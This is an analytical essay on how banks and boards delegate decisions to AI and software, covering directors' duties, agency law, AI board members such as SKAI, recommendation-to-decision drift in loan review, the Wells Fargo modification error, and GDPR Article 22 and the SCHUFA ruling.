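Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost £827 million without his superiors in London knowing. The High Court disqualified three of the bank's former directors. It held that directors may delegate, and may trust the people they delegate to, but must keep enough understanding of the business to supervise them. Few people had asked how Leeson made his reported profits because they looked so good, and people could easily fail to question a model with an excellent record for the same reason.

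Delaware protects directors more explicitly when they rely on others. Debevoise's *Board Oversight of AI* quotes the statute, under which directors are "fully protected" if they rely in good faith on officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. Mondaq's *Board Oversight In The Age Of AI* argues that this protection does not cover AI output, because the statute presupposes people with professional judgement and legal responsibility. The board would have to rely on the humans who used the system and checked its work. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court said the statute protects good-faith reliance but not blind reliance. It found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent in approving the sale of the company after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute talk by its chief executive.

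Delaware courts drew the line between delegating and abdicating in a further group of cases. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a shareholder objected to a contract that put a chief executive in charge of general management and promised him a large payment if the board interfered unreasonably. The court allowed the contract. It treated an informed decision to delegate as a business judgement like any other, but said directors may not hand over the core duties of managing the company, or limit themselves so much that they can no longer use their own judgement.

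A bank's board is delegating if it lets a model decide loans of up to €20,000, caps the total, reads a report on defaults every quarter and can suspend the model overnight, even if the model takes 50,000 decisions a year. A board seems to be abdicating if it resolves to adopt whatever figure a model produces for how much the bank should risk altogether (its risk appetite). Although this is only one decision a year, it is close to the centre of a bank board's job. Davison (2026), in *AI in the boardroom*, reports a similar danger in South Africa, where a legal consultancy believes that directors who adopt an AI model's output as their own decision risk losing the protection of the business judgement rule, which stops courts from second-guessing honest and informed decisions.

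### Software as an instrument

Company law does not generally require a loan officer to be human. The officer's power to commit the bank comes from agency law, under which one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American case law that courts often follow, defines agency as a relationship between persons. The principal agrees that the agent will act on his behalf and under his control. The agent consents and then owes the principal loyalty. A computer program cannot consent or owe loyalty, so the *Restatement* classes it as an instrument of whoever uses it, which means an "AI agent" is not an agent in the legal sense.

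Whether an AI system counts as an office holder affects who can hold whom responsible for its decisions. If a loan officer with a limit of €20,000 approves €200,000, the bank may argue that she had no authority and that the customer should have known. If the customer wins, the bank can still discipline the officer or claim its loss from her. When the bank's software sends the same approval, the bank has made the offer itself and has no agent to discipline or sue. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website's chatbot, which had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, was a separate entity responsible for its own actions.

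In 2020 Singapore's highest court ruled on a dispute between the exchange Quoine and the trading firm B2C2. After a fault on the exchange, B2C2's trading program had sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that B2C2 must have known the price was a mistake. Since the program could not know anything, the court examined what its programmer had known and intended when he wrote it, and it ruled against Quoine. This method suits a program that mechanically follows its author's rules, but it suits a language model much less, because nobody wrote the rules a language model follows.

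Some lawyers would change the classification. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued that the law could treat software as an agent without making it a full person. Roman law did something similar with slaves, who had no legal personality but could make contracts for their owners. Under this approach, the bank would be bound only when its system acted within its actual or apparent authority. This would help the bank only modestly with a mistaken offer of €200,000, because a customer who realises that an offer is a mistake usually cannot hold the bank to it anyway. The bank would still have nobody to recover its losses from.

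People in banking compare AI agents to humans more freely than lawyers do. At a conference in Mumbai, HDFC Bank's chief information officer said that banks will have to authenticate agents and treat them like humans, and that responsibility for whatever an agent does "will finally come back to the bank" (Mathur, 2026, *AI agents could transform banking, but risks remain, say industry experts*). Giving software a login and a spending limit makes sense as a security measure, but it does not make the software an employee. CNA reported that the FSB's final guidance of October 2026 dropped a draft line about treating AI as "synthetic employees".

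### Aiden Insight and SKAI

Some companies say they have put an AI system on their board. In 2014 the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board, though the firm's managing partner later said VITAL had observer status. Fortune (2024) mentions VITAL as a forerunner of Aiden Insight, which Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company (IHC) introduced in February 2024.

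According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, IHC created a new position for Aiden Insight as a non-voting board observer. It attended its first meeting on 6 May 2024 and, according to IHC (2024), analysed decades of business data for the board there. Its successor, Aiden Insight 2.0, attended the board's meeting on the company's first-quarter 2025 results, still as an observer, according to Middle East AI News' *IHC confirms AI board observer as strategic cornerstone*. Rules on who may be a director do not apply, because Aiden Insight advises the board and has never been a director or had a director's powers.

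SKAI, short for Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence, is a more serious case. Samruk-Kazyna is Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, and the government, its only shareholder, elected SKAI to the board on 26 September 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) announced it as a digital independent member with voting rights. The system uses a Kazakh language model and has access to the board's decisions from 2008 onwards. At its first meeting, it reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). An analyst could have reported the same figures, but the fund's chief executive told Birchall's magazine that SKAI also "voted on all the items".

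The vote is hard to reconcile with the country's company law. Under Article 54 of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On joint stock companies*, only an individual may be a director, and a director may not transfer the functions of the post. The fund relies on a separate statute about itself, under which the shareholder elects the board. In a law firm's analysis, *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, Ospanov (2025) answers that this provision settles who elects directors but not who is eligible. General company law also applies wherever the fund's statute has no rule of its own. Kazakhstan's AI law could not have authorised the vote in September, because the president signed it on 17 November 2025 and it took effect two months later, according to PwC's *Президент подписал Закон «Об искусственном интеллекте»* (2025).

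Ospanov also asks who signs for SKAI when the board votes by post. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* records that SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after its election, but that the board met in person only five times in 2025. At least one of SKAI's six meetings must therefore have been a written ballot, and a person must have prepared or submitted its vote. If that person only passed on SKAI's output, the board counted a vote that no individual had cast, but if he used any judgement of his own, he was acting as an unelected director.

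SKAI's vote can change the outcome of a board decision. Since April 2026 the board has had seven human members and SKAI, and it decides by a simple majority of those attending. If the humans favor a proposal four to three and SKAI votes against it, the vote is tied and the proposal fails unless the chairman has a casting vote. Ospanov advises investors to ask for compensation in case a court annuls a decision in which SKAI took part. A lawsuit seems unlikely, though. Only a director who was absent or voted against the decision, or a shareholder whose rights it infringes, can sue, and the sole shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI.

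The fund's descriptions of SKAI have become more cautious. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* still lists it as a member, but not among the four independent directors, and the fund's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* describes it as a platform used in the board's work. The claim that SKAI was independent was always strange, because it runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, a company the fund owns. A human director who depended so heavily on Kazakhtelecom would probably have to declare an interest before voting on matters involving the company. Birchall reports that by November 2026 Kazakhstan's financial regulator had said the appointment breached national law, and that SKAI remained on the board as a pilot.

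No bank is publicly known to have given an AI system a vote on its board. In April 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Британский банк Lloyds ввел ИИ-бота в совет директоров* reported that Lloyds Banking Group had put a bot on its board. According to Birchall, however, Lloyds had acknowledged using an agent that helps directors and executives plan agendas and analyse material before meetings. The bot comes from the software company Board Intelligence, whose chief executive calls a formal vote for AI "a dangerous leap". Mark Freebairn, a headhunter for boards, told Birchall that he knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, but he did not name them.

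Some scholars would welcome more AI systems in such roles. *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), by the law professor Zhaoyi Li, argues that an AI agent could serve effectively in a decision-making role like a human's, and Heminway praises the paper in *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (2026). SKAI is weak evidence for or against this view, because the fund has not published how SKAI voted or whether any decision depended on its vote.

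### Answering to colleagues

The political philosopher Emanuela Ceva's account of office explains why it is troubling for SKAI to vote, even if it votes well. In *Political Corruption* (2021), she and Maria Paola Ferretti describe an institution as a set of connected offices, each with powers that come with a mandate. Because the offices depend on one another, each holder must be able to justify her decisions to the others by showing that her reasons fit the purposes for which she received her powers. Ceva and Ferretti call this office accountability, and they regard corruption as a failure of it.

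A loan officer might refuse an applicant because the applicant's bakery competes with his sister's. If the applicant's probability of default is 9% and the bank's cut-off is 8%, the bank would have required a refusal anyway. The outcome is correct and the bank has lost nothing, but the officer has misused his office because he could not give his real reason to the credit committee. Ceva and Ferretti wrote about public institutions, but the same reasoning applies to a bank, where lending powers also come with a mandate that colleagues rely on each other to follow.

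A scoring model has no relatives to favour, which is a real advantage, but this also raises the question of what it would mean for the model to be accountable in Ceva's sense. In *Automating Anticorruption?* (2022), Ceva and María Carolina Jiménez discuss machine-learning software that helps public bodies detect wrongdoing. They worry that officials cannot account for a process they do not understand, and that officials who leave the process to software may stop feeling responsible for how their institution works. In both cases the officials still have the duty to answer, but they may become less able or less willing to fulfil it.

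A language model can now state its reasons, reply to objections and change its conclusion when someone points out an error. Its stated reasons may be inaccurate, but that alone does not distinguish it from a person, since people also invent respectable reasons after the fact, as the officer with the sister surely would. The better argument that software cannot answer for itself concerns what an answer commits the speaker to. When the officer tells the committee that he refused the baker because of the 9%, he stakes his position on that reason, and the committee can hold him to it if it later finds out about his sister. If a model's explanation turns out to be false, the committee can only turn to the people who built, approved or relied on the model, who were accountable for the decision all along.

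### Companies are not human either

The strongest reply is that an office-holder need not be human, because a bank is not human. It is an artificial person created under statute, and every loan officer's authority derives from its licence. Companies can also hold offices that carry strict duties of loyalty, as when a bank's trust company serves as trustee of a family's money for decades. If the law can create one kind of artificial person and let it hold such an office, it could do the same for AI systems.

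The philosopher Christian List makes the most careful version of this reply in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He and Philip Pettit had argued earlier that a well-organised group can have aims and make judgements that are not simply those of its members. For example, a committee that decides by majority on each premise of an argument may reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. List thinks AI systems resemble such groups because both are goal-directed agents that are not human. He thinks both could, under certain conditions, be responsible and have limited rights and legal personality. He would permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers had built them to act as moral agents, or if someone else had taken on the liability.

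Unlike SKAI, a company that serves as a trustee has a legal personality and money of its own, so the family can sue it and collect. It also has a stable identity. Even if all its staff leave over thirty years, the register still shows the same company, and that company still owes what it promised at the start. It is much less clear what would count as the same AI system. When Aiden Insight 2.0 replaced the original, IHC might have had a new observer or an upgraded old one, but the distinction didn't matter because the observer had no obligations to inherit.

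A legislature could enter an AI system in a register, require a capital fund or insurance, and provide that an updated version inherits the old one's debts. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that existing law already allows something close to this. On his reading, a person could set up a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that requires it to act on a program's output, and then withdraw, leaving a company with no members under the program's control. Other lawyers dispute that courts would accept this. If courts did, such a company might become a director of an ordinary British company that also had at least one human director, as the Companies Act requires.

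A register and a fund do not supply people. Holding a company to account works as well as it does because the company acts through its directors and employees. When the family asks the trust company why it sold the shares, a person has to find out and reply. A fine changes what a company does because its managers fear for their bonuses and its shareholders for their dividends. Bayern's memberless company could pay compensation until its money ran out, but nobody inside it would be ashamed of a mistake or afraid of making another.

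This difference may not be permanent. If an AI system came to care about its own record and could be relied on to keep its commitments, List's comparison would be harder to resist. But a bank has little reason to wait for that, because a human office-holder can already use the system's judgement. Giving the system the office itself would bring the bank no further benefit, and would leave it with an office-holder that cannot bear the consequences of a mistake. The system's vendor might benefit a good deal if courts accepted that the system, rather than the company that built it, was to blame.

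## How a recommendation becomes the decision

Software can determine a bank's decisions without having formal authority to make them. This usually happens through a series of small changes, each made for a sensible reason and often by a manager entitled to make it. The example below, of €20,000 loans at an imaginary bank, shows how this might happen.

### From one input to the default

At first, loan officers read every application and decide for themselves. The credit committee then votes to show them the model's estimate of default risk at the top of each file, as one input among several. The committee records in its minutes that the officer still decides. So far, people with authority have approved every change.

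Applications increase, and an analyst in operations uses the score to sort them. Applicants with a default risk of up to 8% go into a fast queue, where officers only confirm the documents before approving the loan. Everyone else goes to full review. The analyst chose the cutoff to give both teams about the same amount of work, and he did not ask the committee because he saw the choice as a scheduling matter. But an officer who opens a file in full review now knows that the bank considers the applicant risky.

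Next, a project manager redesigns the screen. For applicants above 8%, the form opens with "refuse" already selected and the standard letter attached, so refusing takes one click and approving takes several. She has authority over screens but not over lending, and she does not see saving clicks as a lending decision.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) described a default of this kind at Wells Fargo in its *Consent Order* (2022). The CFPB found that an automated system flagged suspect deposit accounts for employees to review. When the bank then believed that a deposit was fraudulent, largely because of that system, it typically froze all of the customer's accounts. Customers went without their money for at least two weeks on average. The practice lasted until October 2016, and the CFPB put the compensation at over $160 million for more than a million customers. Wells Fargo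 neither admitted nor denied the findings.

At the imaginary bank, the compliance department notices that officers who approve applicants above 8% rarely record why. An override can hide a favour to a friend, so compliance starts requiring a written reason and a team leader's signature. It has the authority to do this, and the rule is reasonable. But officers who follow the recommendation do not have to write anything. If an officer overrides the model and the borrower defaults, the bank has a signed record of her decision, whereas nobody finds out if she refuses someone who would have repaid. Officers will soon learn that refusing is safer for them. Compliance could have avoided this by also asking for reasons in a random sample of refusals.

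### Three minutes a file

Suppose four officers now do the full reviews. Each has 450 working minutes a day, and together they receive 600 files.

4 × 450 = 1,800 minutes

1,800 ÷ 600 = 3 minutes per file

In three minutes, a reviewer can check that the name and address match and compare the income on the form with the payslip. She would probably catch a monthly income of €3,400 that someone had typed as €340. She cannot read a year of bank statements, phone an employer to confirm that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month, or find out whether the applicant missed payments last year because of a divorce or out of habit. Yet this is the kind of information a person could add to the score, since the model already has the figures on the form.

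The average also hides the fact that disagreeing takes longer than agreeing. Suppose a reviewer needs 2 minutes to accept a refusal and 15 to override it, including a phone call and the written reason. If the team overrides *x* of the 600 files, then:

15*x* + 2(600 − *x*) = 1,800

This gives *x* ≈ 46, so the reviewers can override at most 46 refusals a day, even if the model is wrong about 100 of the applicants.

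| Files a day | Minutes per file | Most overrides possible | Share of files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9 | 107 | 54% |
| 400 | 4.5 | 76 | 19% |
| 600 | 3 | 46 | 8% |
| 800 | 2.25 | 15 | 2% |
| 900 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

At 900 files, the reviewers can override a recommendation only by leaving other files unopened. If the override rate fell, the credit committee might conclude that the model had improved, when the reviewers had only become busier. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, would make the problem worse, but the limits in the table apply even to reviewers without this bias.

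Whoever set the number of reviewers had authority over the budget but may never have read the lending mandate. Pressure on such budgets is growing. According to The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, HSBC is considering about 20,000 job cuts on the assumption that AI will shrink its middle and back offices, and Standard Chartered plans to eliminate more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030. Neither bank has singled out loan reviewers. Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the EBA, wants people to check AI credit assessments at many points in the process, not only at the end. If a bank added two more checks without adding staff, reviewers would have one minute for each.

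### Losing the ability to judge unaided

After a few years, some reviewers have never decided on an application without first seeing a score. Nobody chose or approved this. It is uncertain whether this makes them worse at judging applications on their own, and the evidence comes from outside banking.

The best-known field study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), concerns colonoscopy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts how they measured how often experienced doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The share of procedures in which the doctors found at least one fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced AI assistance. Critics objected that the study covered only nineteen doctors and that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas found per procedure also did not fall significantly,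 which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

Recruiters are closer to loan officers because both sort applicants and rarely learn how the ones they rejected would have done. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some recruiters who used generative AI, especially junior ones, had become afraid of parts of the job or felt unable to do them. Some had also stopped thinking about which tasks to give the AI, which is itself a skill. Others expected to develop different skills, such as creativity, and one said that using AI to research the fields she recruited for helped her connect with candidates. These interviews can't show whether recruiters who lost confidence had also lost ability.

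A bank can also lose skill by hiring fewer juniors. Sisodia asks whether finance firms will respond to AI by hiring fewer juniors or by giving them harder work. Hiring fewer saves money now but may leave a firm with too few experienced people later, unless it finds another way to train them.

A bank should care about this even before the evidence is settled, because it must be able to take back the authority it delegates. If nobody left at the bank can assess an applicant without the model, withdrawing the model would stop lending altogether, so the committee would be unlikely to hold a vote on it.

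### Wells Fargo's loan-modification tool

Silent replacement can have its most serious consequences even with simple technology. At Wells Fargo, hundreds of people lost their homes because of an error in ordinary arithmetic.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US government set up the Home Affordable Modification Program to help people who had fallen behind on their mortgages. Gibbs Law Group's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2019), filed on behalf of borrowers, explains that banks had to offer a modified loan to anyone who met the criteria. The modification typically cut payments to 31% of the borrower's income. Wells Fargo used its own software to work out who qualified, and the software overstated the foreclosure attorneys' fees included in the calculation. As a result, some borrowers who met the criteria appeared not to. The bank never charged borrowers the inflated fees, so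 they could not have spotted the error on a bill.

Wells Fargo first disclosed the error in August 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that the bank had refused modifications to about 625 customers who qualified, foreclosed on 400 of them and set aside $8 million in compensation. That November, after a wider review, the bank raised the numbers to 870 refusals and about 545 foreclosures. According to Fortune, the errors affected homeowners in foreclosure between 15 March 2010 and 30 April 2018.

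The CFPB found that Wells Fargo had learned of the problem in late 2013, reviewed it and concluded that it did not affect borrowers' chances of a modification. The bank tried to correct the calculation anyway, but discovered in March 2018 that the correction had not worked. The CFPB counted about 3,200 accounts with wrong outcomes, many more than the bank had reported in 2018, and put the compensation for them at about $77.2 million.

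The borrowers' lawyers also alleged that the bank had failed to test its software properly, although the government offered a free tool for the same calculation, and that it had hidden from its regulators an error it found in October 2015. One plaintiff, Debora Granja, said that bank representatives first told her she would easily qualify. Around 2012, they told her that she did not, and the bank foreclosed on her home in California. In September 2018, her former husband received a letter from Wells Fargo explaining that it should have approved the modification. If her account is accurate, the representatives she first spoke to were right that she qualified, but the bank followed the calculation instead.

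The case settled. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Final Approval of Class Settlement* (2020) gave $18.5 million to 510 people who had lost their homes, on top of the $15 million the bank had already paid them. The plaintiffs' expert had estimated their losses at $65 million. A supplementary settlement of $21.8 million in January 2022 brought the total to $40.3 million, according to Shaak's *Class Action Lawsuit Argues Wells Fargo Needs to Do More for Consumers*. That is about $79,000 per person before legal costs.

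The government had the authority to set the criteria and Wells Fargo's managers had the authority to choose the software, but nobody with authority decided to refuse people who met the criteria. More reviewers might not have helped, because a reviewer with three minutes would have seen a plausible fee and moved on. Recalculating a sample of cases by hand would have been more likely to expose the error. Even then, someone would have had to take the discrepancy seriously, and the people who examined it in 2013 decided it was harmless.

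### When AI writes the case summary

A reviewer who doubts a score can still open the file and look at the evidence. Generative AI changes this when it also prepares what she reads. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) describes how such systems can extract figures from tax forms and payslips, summarise a borrower's explanations, point out missing information and draft the credit memorandum without doing the scoring. *CredWise* (2026) presents a system that assembles evidence for a person, who makes the final lending decision. It keeps the default prediction, the relevant lending policy, the explanation and the financial analysis separate so that she can inspect each one. This design is sensible, but she still starts from the material the system retrieved.

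Suppose a self-employed caterer earned almost nothing in March and April because she was recovering from surgery, and her file contains a letter from the hospital. The AI summary accurately describes her income as irregular, with two months far below average, but omits the letter. The reviewer sees a 9% default risk and a summary that seems to explain it, and accepts the recommended refusal. The software has selected both the conclusion and the evidence the reviewer sees. Because the two agree, the reviewer may treat the summary as a second opinion, even though it omits the one document that might have led to a different decision.

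Credit committees have always relied on memoranda, and the analysts who write them also leave things out. A current model can read all twelve months of bank statements when a reviewer has only three minutes, and it might well have found the letter. In a busy bank, AI summaries could easily give reviewers a fuller picture than they had before.

A model instructed to list the main risks will produce a different summary from one told to give the facts for and against the loan. If a software team writes those instructions and the committee never reads them, the team influences lending in the same way as the analyst who picked 8%. A badly worded instruction can cause the same omission in all 600 files, whereas an analyst's blind spots affect only the files she handles. Generating the summary again is a poor test, because a model can repeat its mistake. *CredWise* cites an earlier study in which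 language models gave highly consistent ratings that did not necessarily match people's ratings.

Counting only the decisions that AI carries out by itself would miss this kind of influence. Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues (2026), in *From Information to Delegation*, tried to measure it among consumers by analysing 1.5 million prompts that 6,304 people in the United States and India sent to ChatGPT and Gemini between August and October 2025. In 58.6% of the American conversations about financial services and 49.7% of the Indian ones, users asked for help that could shape a decision, such as comparing mortgages or planning how to pay off a debt. They asked the AI to act for them in only 0.3% of the American conversations and 0.1% of the Indian ones.

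The gap is so large that the study's weaknesses probably do not reverse it, but they affect how it should be interpreted. The participants were volunteers and mostly young. The "shape" category includes help with problems such as a double charge, which may not involve much of a decision. Chat assistants in 2025 also had few ways to move anyone's money, which partly explains the low figure for acting. Bilal and colleagues conclude that regulators should examine how far AI shapes decisions, and not just whether it executes them. Although the study did not cover bank staff, this conclusion applies to banks as well.

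### Whether AI erodes institutions

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that AI does damage well beyond individual decisions because it erodes expertise, short-circuits decision-making and isolates people from one another. The two law professors call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", such as courts, universities and the press. They do not discuss banks, but part of their argument applies to banks too. They argue that automation removes the points in a hierarchy where people stop to reflect and disagree, which an institution needs to adapt when circumstances change.

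If a bank's reviewers keep approving caterers whom the model would refuse, their overrides can show the committee that the model misjudges caterers. When the reviewers have time for only fifteen overrides a day, the committee learns much less, and the cut-off may stay the same long after the business has changed. Staff can also become isolated from one another, because a trainee who would once have asked the veteran at the next desk about a skipper's loan can now ask the software, and the veteran never hears about the case.

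The main reply is that banks gave up much of this discretion long before AI, as Gulzar Singh points out in Retail Banker International. Singh adds that each change made banks faster and more consistent. With a fixed cut-off, two applicants with the same finances get the same answer whichever officer is on duty, and an officer cannot turn down a baker to protect his own sister's shop. The American mortgage programme required banks to help every borrower who qualified, which limited the banks' discretion for the borrowers' benefit.

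Consistency also spreads mistakes, as it did at Wells Fargo, but it makes them easier to correct. A bank that finds an error in a formula can recalculate every case and identify the people it wronged. It could not do this if hundreds of officers had each misjudged borrowers in their own way.

The reply rebuts the claim that automation inevitably destroys an institution, since banks have used scorecards for decades and still function, but it does not show that the process is harmless. Singh himself believes that banks gradually lose the ability to defend their decisions while their performance figures stay stable. A scorecard also left the rest of the file for the officer to read, which an AI summary may not do.

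Hartzog and Silbey attribute the harm to how AI systems work when used as designed. But at the imaginary bank, most of the harm came from the preselected refusal, the one-sided rule about written reasons and the number of reviewers. The same four people, with the same model and 200 files a day, could have overridden more than half of its recommendations.

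## Where the law separates advice from decision

A bank officer who spends three minutes on each file before signing a refusal may be making the decision or only signing off on the model's. Data protection law has to distinguish between the two because it gives applicants more rights when a machine decides than when it advises. In the European Union, the distinction can also determine whether the bank was allowed to refuse the applicant through that process.

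### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed how organisations in the EU use information about people since May 2018. Under Article 22, a person has the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her. A decision is covered only if no human played a real part in it and it seriously affects someone. A recital, an explanatory paragraph in the law's preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 therefore applies if the bank's software sends the applicant at 9% her letter before anyone has looked at the file.

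The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reads the right in Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so customers do not have to claim it, and a bank can breach it even if no customer complains.

The prohibition has three exceptions. A bank may leave the decision to software if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the customer explicitly consents. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful when refusing means getting no loan, so the contract exception is more useful to lenders.

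How much lenders can automate depends on what "necessary" means. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities that has since become the European Data Protection Board, took a narrow view in guidelines it adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. It said automation is not necessary if an organisation has an effective and less intrusive way to decide, but accepted that a very large number of applications could make it impractical for people to sift them. By that reasoning, a lender with 20,000 files a day has a better case for automating than one with 200 files and four officers who have time to read them, although a bank could create the need for automation by not hiring people to read applications.

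A bank that relies on contract or consent to automate a decision must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. An automated decision may use sensitive data, such as health records, only with the customer's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. This could work against a self-employed caterer with two months of low income. The hospital letter that explains those months is health data, so software that decides alone may have to ignore it unless she agrees to its use.

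Noguera's *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* (2024) reports that companies generally believed a human at the last step kept them outside Article 22, even if that person relied heavily on a score. The Working Party had already warned against token involvement. It wanted the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. The Court of Justice first considered the point in OQ v. Land Hessen, after a German woman asked why she could not get a loan.

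### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks and other businesses how likely people are to pay their debts. It scores each person by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. OQ, the woman in the case, applied for a loan, and the lender refused after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong.

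SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in general terms, as Nathan Genicot recounts in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). It would not disclose the factors it had used or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in June 2020. She took the commissioner to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether a score is already an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. SCHUFA tried to have the question dismissed, arguing in part that it had given OQ enough information and had already erased the score.

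On 7 December 2023, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the score plays a determining role in whether someone gets credit. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. To assess the score's effect on applicants, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low.

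They also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. If SCHUFA had only prepared a decision that the bank then took, OQ could not have demanded this information from SCHUFA. She could have asked the bank, but a bank generally does not know how an agency calculates its scores. Companies could also have easily avoided the prohibition by splitting the work between two firms.

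Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless an exception covers it. The contract exception fits a credit agency poorly, because the agency neither has a contract with the person it scores nor plans to enter one. The Wiesbaden court thought that only section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act could authorise SCHUFA's scoring, but it seriously doubted that the section did so, since it regulates how businesses use scores and not how agencies produce them. The Court of Justice left the German judges to decide whether the section was sufficient; if it was not, SCHUFA had been scoring people without a legal basis.

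### Drawing strongly on a score

Suppose the applicant's 9% comes from a credit agency rather than the bank's own model. The bank recommends refusal for everyone above 8% and sends those files to its four officers. When 600 files arrive in a day, the officers have time for at most 46 overrides, so at least 92% of the refusals stand. That probably counts as "almost all cases", although the Court gave no percentage. When 200 files arrive, the officers could override more than half. If they did, the agency's score would be closer to advice, even though the agency had done the same thing on both days.

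Genicot makes this criticism in general terms in Verfassungsblog. Whether a score counts as a decision depends on how the lender uses it, which the agency may not know. The agency must tell people some things before it processes their data, so it would need to know in advance how its customers will use the score. The same score might also go to a landlord, an employer or an insurer. Genicot suggests treating every agency score as a decision. He points to the American Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however the scores are later used.

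A rule that treats every score as a decision would be easier to apply, but it would stretch the word "decision" to cover scores that lenders barely look at. It would be simpler to require an explanation whenever someone is scored, whether or not the score decides anything.

Another weakness of the factual test is that officers can agree with the score at a high rate because they sign without reading or because they read every file and found the score was right. If a careful officer would refuse 95 out of 100 applicants above the cut-off anyway, the bank will refuse almost all of them however carefully it works. Counting refusals would make an accurate score look more like a decision than an inaccurate score would. A court would have to find out what would have happened without the score, which few banks record.

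The ruling also treats the agency as having made the decision, which is odd because the agency supplied only the 9% figure, and the credit committee set the 8% limit. Even if the agency fully explained its calculation, it could not tell her why 9% was too high. The Court was trying to ensure that someone owed her an explanation, and the ruling does that, but it leaves out the committee's part in the decision.

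If the bank built the model itself, there is no gap between two companies, because the bank both holds the information and makes the decision. The question is then whether the officer has a real part in the refusal. An officer with three minutes and a form preset to "refuse" has the formal power to change the outcome, which meets part of the Working Party's standard, but he cannot consider all the relevant data, which is the other part. The bank would be unwise to rely on his signature to stay outside Article 22, but it could fall back on the contract exception, which SCHUFA lacked.

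### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The current text forbids solely automated decisions, with listed exceptions. The Commission's version would allow them, but only in the listed cases. Automation could also count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise".

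EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), a paper by a network of European digital rights groups, objects to both changes. It describes the new structure as a conditional permission, which it considers a weaker safeguard than a prohibition. EDRi policy officer Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal warned in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (Vorniceanu, 2026) that a company could justify automation simply because its business model depends on it. In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities also supported keeping Article 22 as a prohibition in principle.

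The change of structure matters less than the argument about it suggests, because "you may not, unless" and "you may, only if" allow the same decisions when the lists that follow are the same. The order of words can still influence judges, who tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and the SCHUFA judgment relied on the rule being a prohibition. But a bank would gain more from the new test of necessity. With 200 files a day, its four officers have time to judge every application properly, so the bank could hardly call automation necessary under the Working Party's reading. Under the Commission's wording, the fact that the officers could do the work would no longer count against the bank.

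The Council of the EU, where member state governments negotiate, went back to the old structure. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the Commission's redesign from an early Council text. By April, the country chairing the talks had proposed a version that keeps the prohibition and its limited exemptions, according to the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). However, a recital in the May draft, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), keeps the looser idea of necessity by allowing a controller to automate a decision even if a human could also make it. Under this recital, the controller should use the least intrusive automated method if several work equally well.

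Recitals are not binding in the way articles are, but courts use them to interpret unclear words such as "necessary". The governments have therefore kept the form of the strict rule while giving banks much of what they would have gained from relaxing it. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) records that the next draft changed neither the article nor the recital.

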